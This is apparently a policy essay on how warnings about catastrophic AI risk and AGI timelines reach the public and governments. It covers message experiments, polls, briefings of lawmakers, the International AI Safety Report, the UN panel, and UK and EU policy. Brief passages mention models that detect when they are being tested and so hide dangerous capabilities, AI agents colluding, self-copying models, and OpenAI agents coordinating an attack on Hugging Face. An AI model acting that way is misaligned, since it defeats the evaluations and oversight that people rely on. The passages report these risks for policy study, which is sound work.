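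There is even less evidence on whether the messenger matters. Field came close to testing this in his survey of AI experts, when he randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: a text on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or a WIRED article that avoided AGI and existential risk. None of them shifted opinions much. However, with 111 participants, each group averaged fewer than 30 people, and the readings differed in author, argument and time frame. A proper test would show everyone the same forecast and change only the name of the person making it.

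### Writing down an uncertain date

Menon and Zhang's participants read a forecast that named a single year, but most forecasters hold more complicated views. Research in other fields shows how readers interpret more complicated forecasts.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people to put numbers on these terms in sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers differed from the official meanings even when they could see the definitions. In a later study in 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that people interpret such terms as closer to 50% than the scientists meant, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range next to the term reduced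 the error. With AI, this error could make a warning more frightening than its author intended, because a reader who sees that extinction is "very unlikely" may imagine a chance of 20% or 30%.

Speakers may avoid ranges because they worry about sounding unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. Numerical ranges lowered trust only slightly, if at all, and most of the loss came from describing the uncertainty in words. The experiments used figures about existing facts, such as the level of immigration, so a forecast with a range of two to fifty years may well lower trust more.

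Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will automate all AI research by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2036 and an 80% chance by the end of 2050. She could write this forecast in three ways.

| Format | What she writes |
| --- | --- |
| Headline date | "AI could automate AI research by 2028." |
| Range | "AI will probably automate AI research between 2029 and 2050." |
| Probability by date | "The chance is 10% by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2050." |

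All of these are true to her forecast, and so is "AI is about as likely as not to need more than ten years". If nothing has happened by 2029, the headline date will look like a failed prediction, although she gave a 90% chance that nothing would happen by then. The range covers 70% of her probability but leaves out the early arrival that a government might most want to prepare for. Only the last version includes both early arrival and her 20% chance of a date after 2050 or never.

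### Which warnings people find compelling

Campaigners have run their own tests of which messages make people act, and messages about extinction have done badly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, then showed each participant 15 sets of four and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

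This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds, so even the message in last place might persuade a lot of people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to something nobody has experienced. Those explanations are plausible, but a ranking can't test them. The researchers are also advocates who want to use worries about jobs and children to build demand for regulation.

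Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who acted. Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial.

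The post also reports that people were more willing to act on a harm that was happening now. This may not conflict with Menon and Zhang's result, because they changed only the date, whereas a present harm usually differs from a future one in many other ways. Residents who oppose a data centre, for example, can see the site, talk to their neighbours about it and ask the council to refuse permission. Moving the date of superintelligence from 2060 to 2030 doesn't give people similar ways to see the harm or act against it.

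A future danger can also be compelling if the story focuses on a particular person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports.

Warnings about extinction may work better at the end of an argument than at the start. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends beginning with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, and finally discussing future catastrophes. This wasn't a randomised comparison, so something other than the order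 may explain the reactions.

### Concern and priority in the polls

Polls find broad support for regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that most Americans preferred binding oversight to the alternatives, and that 86% supported a guaranteed off switch. The institute is an advocacy group, and respondents had little apparent reason to oppose an off switch unless the question mentioned a drawback. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found that a large majority of AI users supported slowing AI development, which is harder to agree to than an off switch.

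People can support a rule without thinking about it when they vote. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, but they describe AI as an issue that hasn't strongly polarised politics in advanced democracies.

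AI's rank also depends on what pollsters compare it with. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) reports a survey that asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without offering a list. Only 9% named AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports a different survey, which asked Australians to choose the top three AI priorities for their government. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first, but respondents were already thinking about AI and compared this priority only with other AI priorities.

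The trend in public concern about losing control of AI is also unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it had held steady at around 60%. According to the LessWrong post, the Seismic Foundation, where two of those researchers work, found that it had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures may come from different survey questions. Opinion could also have changed since the AI Policy Institute's poll, which came out before the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

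### Emails to state legislators

Politicians can act on a warning without waiting for voters, but very few experiments have tested what gets their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly varying the content of the message (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

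Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to more material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in every 100 would have done so with either kind of message. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Ethical arguments worked as well as economic ones. Offices in better-resourced legislatures were more likely to engage, and so were offices in states with less experience of AI policy.

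The experiment measured only clicks, which are at most a first step toward changing a legislator's vote. A click may come from an aide who is curious or wants to know what the other side is saying. Before a vote changes, the legislator has to hear about the material, believe it, care about it more than competing issues and have a bill to vote on, and lobbyists may be arguing against that bill. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and the stories weren't about extinction.

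### Briefings by advocates

The best-known account of warning politicians about extinction from AI is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in which García Martínez describes her meetings with members of the UK's parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. She works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a global ban on developing superintelligence. One in three of the politicians she met publicly backed the group's campaign, which acknowledged the concern that AI could cause extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never sign something so strongly worded.

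This is a self-report by an advocate, with no comparison group. Politicians who agree to a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, and some may have held these views already. But public signatures are better evidence than compliments, which García Martínez notes don't mean much because parliamentarians are so polite.

She attributes much of the success to who was giving the warning. If she said that AI could wipe out humanity, listeners would ask her to prove it, and she didn't think she had the authority to convince them. So she showed them the Statement on AI Risk and let them read the list of signatories. When some objected that technology executives were just hyping their products, she answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak out. She also brought polls and newspaper articles, so it is impossible to tell how much the names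 contributed. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which politicians see the list first, but it would need many more meetings. With 35 politicians in each group, and a third of them signing on average, it could only reliably detect a difference in signing rates of at least about 30 percentage points.

García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Few of their offices had anyone with time to research it. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and a parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. People who know this little about AI can't easily judge whether a two-year timeline is more credible than a twenty-year one, so they have to decide whom to trust.

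ControlAI has since taken its message to the United States, where it reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That figure doesn't measure how many of them it persuaded.

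## Expert assessments written for governments

Governments have asked groups of experts to assess the evidence so that ministers don't have to choose between individual warnings. The best-known assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition.

### How the International AI Safety Report gets written

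Governments nominate the panel that advises Bengio and colleagues on the International AI Safety Report, but they don't choose the writers. Over 30 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members for the 2026 edition. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at the country's national science agency.

A separate team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review the early drafts. The panel then comments on a complete draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

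Governments do not have to approve the wording of the International AI Safety Report, but they do have to approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports. Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that procedures like this are one reason an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Bengio's team can publish much more often, but governments can more easily ignore a report whose wording they never agreed to. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although American companies make many of the systems it assesses.

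The contributors disagree about a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers in 2026, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Their disagreements appear mostly as "some experts" and "others", with references to published work on each side. A disclaimer says that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. Readers can therefore see that experts disagree about loss of control, but not which contributors took which side.

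Governments asked for a summary of the science without policy recommendations, but some readers thought it contained them. A photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) described the first full edition as pushing for tighter regulation, and a sustainable development institute covered the second under the title *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The mistake is understandable, since Bengio and colleagues' statement that combining several safeguards "offers more robust risk management" sounds a lot like advice.

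### From the interim report to the second edition

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, by Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024), came out in May 2024 and drew on 75 experts. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio described the interim report's scope as broad, ranging from biased outputs and disinformation to loss of control. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with about 100 contributors and a similarly broad scope.

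Writing on that edition ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on several of the hardest reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. His team has since published shorter updates between editions, including one on new capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November.

For the second edition, in February 2026, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI, dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new United Nations panel would cover the broader harms. The team also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

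### Four versions of 2030

In the report, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 and consider all of them plausible. They don't name a year for AGI or for any catastrophe.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
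| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant but struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries ran out |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | Computer chips, which improved steadily for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

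They found little agreement among experts about which scenario is most likely, and gave no probability for any of them. The closest they came was citing a pilot study on whether AI could compress six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, into two. In that study, AI forecasting experts put the chance of this happening in the next few years at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%.

Scenarios are most useful for testing policies. Hiring government staff who can evaluate AI models would help in all four of these futures. An international agreement to slow down training could matter enormously in the fourth but would have little effect in the first, because there would be little to slow down. A government that can't tell which future is coming can start with measures that work in most of them and prepare other measures in case it needs them.

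Almost any state of AI in 2030 will resemble one of the four scenarios, because they range from stagnation to human-level AI. Nobody will be able to check whether they were right, as people could with Matt Clifford's two-year timeline once the two years had passed. The scenarios also describe only capabilities, so a minister who wants to know when people might die still has to estimate every step from those capabilities to deaths.

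Bengio and colleagues extend one trend to particular years, and their projection was soon out of date. Their report covers evidence published before December 2025 and assumes that the length of software tasks AI can complete 80% of the time doubles every seven months. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks at that success rate in August 2025, so AI would have reached four-hour tasks in about July 2027. By Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours by March 2026, a month after the report came out.

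A forecast about mathematics was no more accurate. The median expert in a study they cite expected that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems. Within five months, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reported a top score of 88% on the main set, which also includes harder problems.

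### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because AI can gain a capability in months, while researchers need longer to learn how people use it.

Their discussion of computing power illustrates the danger of acting too early. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If training methods keep improving at the highest estimated rate, developers in 2030 could match today's models with 10 to 100 times less computing power. The law would then miss models as dangerous as those it was written for, and officials and companies might have spent years building procedures around it.

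Governments can reduce the dilemma by agreeing in advance how to respond to evidence that doesn't exist yet. A government could decide now that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a virus, the developer must restrict access to the model. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, singled out such "if-then" commitments in his foreword to the 2026 edition.

These commitments depend on tests that detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A government that has promised to act on a test result could then fail to respond to a dangerous model. It would also need other triggers, such as incidents, reports from company staff or evidence of how criminals are using the models.

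### The Government Office for Science's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The office worked with outside experts to identify five uncertainties, including how capable and safe AI would become, who would control it and how well countries would cooperate. It combined different outcomes for these uncertainties into five scenarios set in 2030.

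The OECD's scenarios are mostly about the technology, but these are also about society. In one scenario, criminals misuse many moderately capable systems that the authorities struggle to police. In another, a company releases what looks like AGI, which seems to behave well, but nobody is sure that people could control it if it didn't. Another is called "AI Disappoints". Two governments with identical AI in 2030 could face very different problems, which a list of capabilities wouldn't show.

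The paper concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought the likelihood very low. Rishi Sunak published it alongside a speech in which he said people didn't need to lose sleep over this risk. The first conclusion is easy to defend, since nobody can rule out many of the things that might happen to a new technology. But it is of very little use to a minister, because it would be true whether the risk was one in a million or one in three.

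Days later, more than 100 civil society groups, unions and individuals objected that the summit focused on remote dangers from the most advanced AI and neglected the people AI was already affecting. This criticism applies less to the scenarios than to the summit, because several scenarios are about lost jobs, crime and inequality.

### The Gladstone report

In late 2022 the US State Department paid Gladstone AI to assess the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone was a small company that trained officials in the subject. Its three writers spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and staff at the leading AI companies. They published *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* in March 2024.

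"Defense in Depth", a 2024 report by Gladstone AI commissioned by the US State Department, warned that in the worst case AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", and urged the government to act quickly and decisively. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, it recommended specific policies: a new federal agency, a ban on training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and possibly criminal penalties for publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

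Interviews can uncover fears that employees won't express publicly. In private conversations with Gladstone, some people at AI companies put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at 4% to 20%. Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably quite biased. No such incident occurred that year, which is only weak evidence against even the 20% estimate.

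Gladstone didn't survey the companies' staff, so readers couldn't tell whether its anonymous sources were typical employees or the most frightened ones it could find. Readers also couldn't question those sources. The State Department's name gave the report much of its prominence, but according to a notice on its first page, the report didn't reflect the department's views. By publication, one of the writers had left to run a political action committee that campaigned for AI safety.

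Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt Gladstone's proposed ban on training. The ban would also become less effective as training methods improve, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe with fixed limits on computing power. Still, the plan was specific enough for officials to accept or reject.

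### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region of the world and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

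The panel's job is to assess the science without prescribing policy. Before it had published anything, Oweke, who had represented developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, questioned how independent it could be, because four members work mainly for large American technology companies. Developing countries had wanted governments to have more say in choosing the members, but richer countries had strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

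The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members describe it as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. They warn that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but the summary doesn't define a catastrophe or estimate how likely one is. The General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses of AI, so it can't consider military ones such as nuclear command.

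The panel sorts future developments into the short, medium and long term without giving years. It puts self-improving AI and an exponential acceleration of the technology in the long term. This wording is consistent both with the AI Futures Project's forecast of something similar in 2027 and with a reading of "long term" as 2050.

The figures in the report allow for almost as much disagreement. The United Nations panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, that length would grow 64-fold between July 2026 and January 2030, from four hours to about six working weeks. At the faster rate, it would grow about 1,450-fold, to nearly three working years.

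The panel did better at identifying a type of danger. Its report warned that groups of AI agents could create new risks, including collusion, but did not indicate how soon. Later that month, OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face.

The co-chairs were blunter when they spoke for themselves. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes Ressa as saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, replaced the quoted words with an ellipsis in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

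Bengio said at the launch that science couldn't guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Shein's article presented this as the whole assessment's startling conclusion. Bengio's statement is much weaker than a prediction of such harm, and it resembles the British finding that nobody could rule out an existential threat.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was more direct, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel also leans toward early action in its account of the evidence dilemma. It puts more emphasis on the risk that proof may arrive too late than on the harm a hasty rule could do, while Bengio's other report treats the two as equal parts of the problem.

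The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish a further annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Governments shouldn't treat that report and the next International AI Safety Report as fully independent opinions. Besides Bengio, the two projects shared other contributors in 2026, including the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, and the UN panel cites the safety report as a source.

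### What ministers gain and lose from a joint text

An official can dismiss Hinton or Jacob Coxon as one worried person. It is harder to dismiss a text that experts from over 30 countries, the main AI companies and their critics have all had a chance to correct. Reviewers can catch a weak source or an exaggerated claim before a minister repeats it. A joint text is also less likely to depend on one person's career, shareholdings or mood.

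Apart from delay, the drawback is that readers lose sight of the experts at the extremes. Suppose 90 experts put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and ten put it at 30%. The average is about 3%, as it would be if all 100 had said 3%. "Some experts consider this plausible" would be true in both cases. But in the first case, a government should find out what the ten believe that the others don't, while in the second, it would matter little which expert it questioned.

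Bengio's team devotes a whole section to loss of control, a danger it admits AI systems can't yet pose. It also dropped bias and privacy, which made speculative risks a larger part of the report. People who think extinction gets too much attention can object to both choices. The team answers that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or that governments must act on it. It also puts harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, ahead of loss of control.

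The complaint that the report understates experts' concern is at least as strong. The 2026 edition's executive summary describes loss of control but doesn't mention extinction, which appears only in the detailed section, as something "some experts" consider plausible. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A minister who read only the summary wouldn't learn from it that so many researchers were worried.

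The survey had a low response rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who both contributed to the report, distrust all such probabilities. But Bengio and colleagues printed forecasters' estimates of how likely AI progress is to accelerate, which are also personal judgements about something unprecedented. They could print the extinction estimates too, with the same warnings about how little anyone knows.

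## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United Nations responded

Within five months of the Statement on AI Risk, Rishi Sunak, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and UN secretary-general António Guterres had all cited it in speeches. It is easy for a politician to quote a warning, so what governments funded, set up or made law is better evidence of how seriously they took it, although they also had other reasons to spend money on AI.

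### The British record

| Date | What officials said | What they funded, founded or enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Britain needs its own expertise in large AI models | £100 million for a taskforce |
| May 2023 | The risks of AI extend to "existential threats" | Nothing new |
| October 2023 | Preventing extinction should be a global priority | Plans for an AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | AI could do "catastrophic" harm | The institute, and an international scientific report |
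| July 2024 | Developers of the most powerful models should face legal requirements | No bill |
| February 2025 | The institute should concentrate on security | A new name, the AI Security Institute |
| September 2026 | AI company heads are right that they can't prevent disaster alone | Still no frontier AI bill |

The warnings of May 2023 seem to have changed the purpose of the British government's first taskforce funding, but they didn't prompt it. When the government announced the taskforce in April, it talked mostly about making Britain competitive. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street, and the official account listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety released its statement, which all three men had signed. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor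 who had recently written in the Financial Times about the dangers of a race to "God-like AI", and under him the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, two days after Matt Clifford's television interview. Governments don't usually arrange an international summit in two days, so the interview is unlikely to have caused it.

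In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and then played down its urgency. He called losing control of AI one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and many of the biggest developers were worried. This argument does not depend on when a loss of control might happen. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) made the same mistake as some headlines in May by presenting a comparison of priorities as a comparison of the size of the risks.

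Sunak also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. The government would first learn to test the models itself, instead of relying on companies to check their own.

The same speech included almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computing, together about 35 times what the taskforce had received. The ratio doesn't measure how worried Sunak was, because testing AI is much cheaper than building computers. He presented safety and growth as one policy, saying that Britain would attract jobs and investment by leading the world in safe AI.

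### The Bletchley summit

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had invited China against the advice of some in his own party, and China signed alongside the United States. The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration doesn't use the word "extinction" or give a date or probability for such harm. Governments that disagreed about much else could accept this wording, partly because it didn't oblige them to do anything specific.

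The summit's practical results came from side agreements. Several governments and companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release, but a company that refused would face no penalty. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Sunak had proposed modelling on the climate panel.

In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that ministers also needed to prepare Britain itself for AI. A summit on international risk does little for a council that has to decide whether to use AI in social care, or for a worker whose job is changing.

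### The institute's new name and the missing bill

The AI Safety Institute is the most durable British response to the warnings. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It can tell ministers and companies what it finds, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The institute kept working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the change narrowed its focus towards the most extreme dangers, although some people took the new name as a retreat from safety.

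Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in its first legislative programme in July 2024. More than two years later the government had not introduced a bill. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

Ministers have never given one clear reason for the delay. In January 2025 they adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, which called for far more computing power and faster adoption of AI in public services. The plan is compatible with his warning, since someone can want both more AI in hospitals and stricter rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The government acted on the plan first. It also wanted American investment and good relations with Donald Trump's administration, which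 opposes new rules of this kind.

### Ursula von der Leyen's statements

Von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it, but she didn't say when the window would close. She wanted Europe to lead a new global framework and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

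By 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was giving dates for when AI would approach human reasoning. In February, she told the Paris summit that "some expect" this within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May, she was presenting the forecast as the Commission's own. She said on 20 May that when officials negotiated the current budget, they had thought this would happen around 2050, but "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

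The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request for the evidence. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. If von der Leyen based her "next year" on his remark, she turned the early end of a range into an expectation, as happened with Clifford's two years.

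In November 2025, scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. Their letter had 73 signatories when they published it, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. The scientists argued that the three executives had a financial interest in such predictions, and they asked the Commission to evaluate companies' claims and seek independent advice. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

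The scientists' complaint about the sources is hard to answer. Better evidence was available in May 2025, including METR's first study of time horizons and the AI Impacts surveys. If the Commission had taken both dates from the 2016 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, it would have reported a change of 14 years, which is still large but much less startling than a jump from 2050 to 2026. The two comparisons are not equivalent, though, because the surveys asked about machines that can do every task, a far higher bar than "approach human reasoning".

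The claim has held up better than its sources. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the letter stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Two months after the speech, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their mathematics has improved enormously since. Whether this counts as approaching human reasoning depends on what "reasoning" includes, which von der Leyen never defined.

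Her date for AI approaching human reasoning mattered little to the decision she was defending, because a more flexible budget would be useful whether that happened in 2026 or 2040. She wanted the flexibility because officials had allocated 90% of the current budget in advance, and she mentioned floods and heatwaves as well as AI.

Some EU spending on AI depends heavily on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. At the Paris summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) object that the Commission has built expectations of AGI into such plans. They cite its AI strategy, in which the Commission tells organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make policy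 decisions, and its aim of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 48% of the electricity in and around Dublin in 2023. If AGI is decades away, Europe could spend this money and electricity on data centres whose chips will be obsolete by the time it arrives.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains no timeline for catastrophic AI risk. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI systems mainly according to their use and set strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing. Negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023, three months after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction risk from AI.

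These rules cover systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists examples, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, and much of the rest of the list closely follows a voluntary code that the G7 countries published two days before the summit. These overlaps are some of the clearest documentary evidence that the diplomacy of 2023 influenced a law. The list isn't exhaustive, but the largest harm in it is a chain reaction that affects "an entire city", which is far short of extinction.

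A model comes under the rules because of what it can do. The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out how this works. A model counts as having systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Its scientific panel can prompt such a decision by issuing an alert. The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common approximation for training is

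calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. One with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

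A threshold like this lets people who expect superintelligence in 2027 and people who expect it in 2070 agree on the same law, because few models will qualify if progress is slow. It also has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues describe for any fixed limit on computing power. As training methods improve, the larger model in this example could have an equally capable successor that falls below the threshold. Parliament and member states anticipated this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate individual models, but officials then have to notice the problem in time.

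Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies following the code must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they can't relax the standard when a promising model fails it. They rarely have to publish the results.

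The code does require companies that sign it to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level of risk that any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. This is close to a complete warning, which politicians almost never receive, but it goes to the Commission, and the public may see only a summary.

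The rules may miss the dangers that most worry people with short timelines. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only to speed up its own research may fall outside it, at least until the company releases something.

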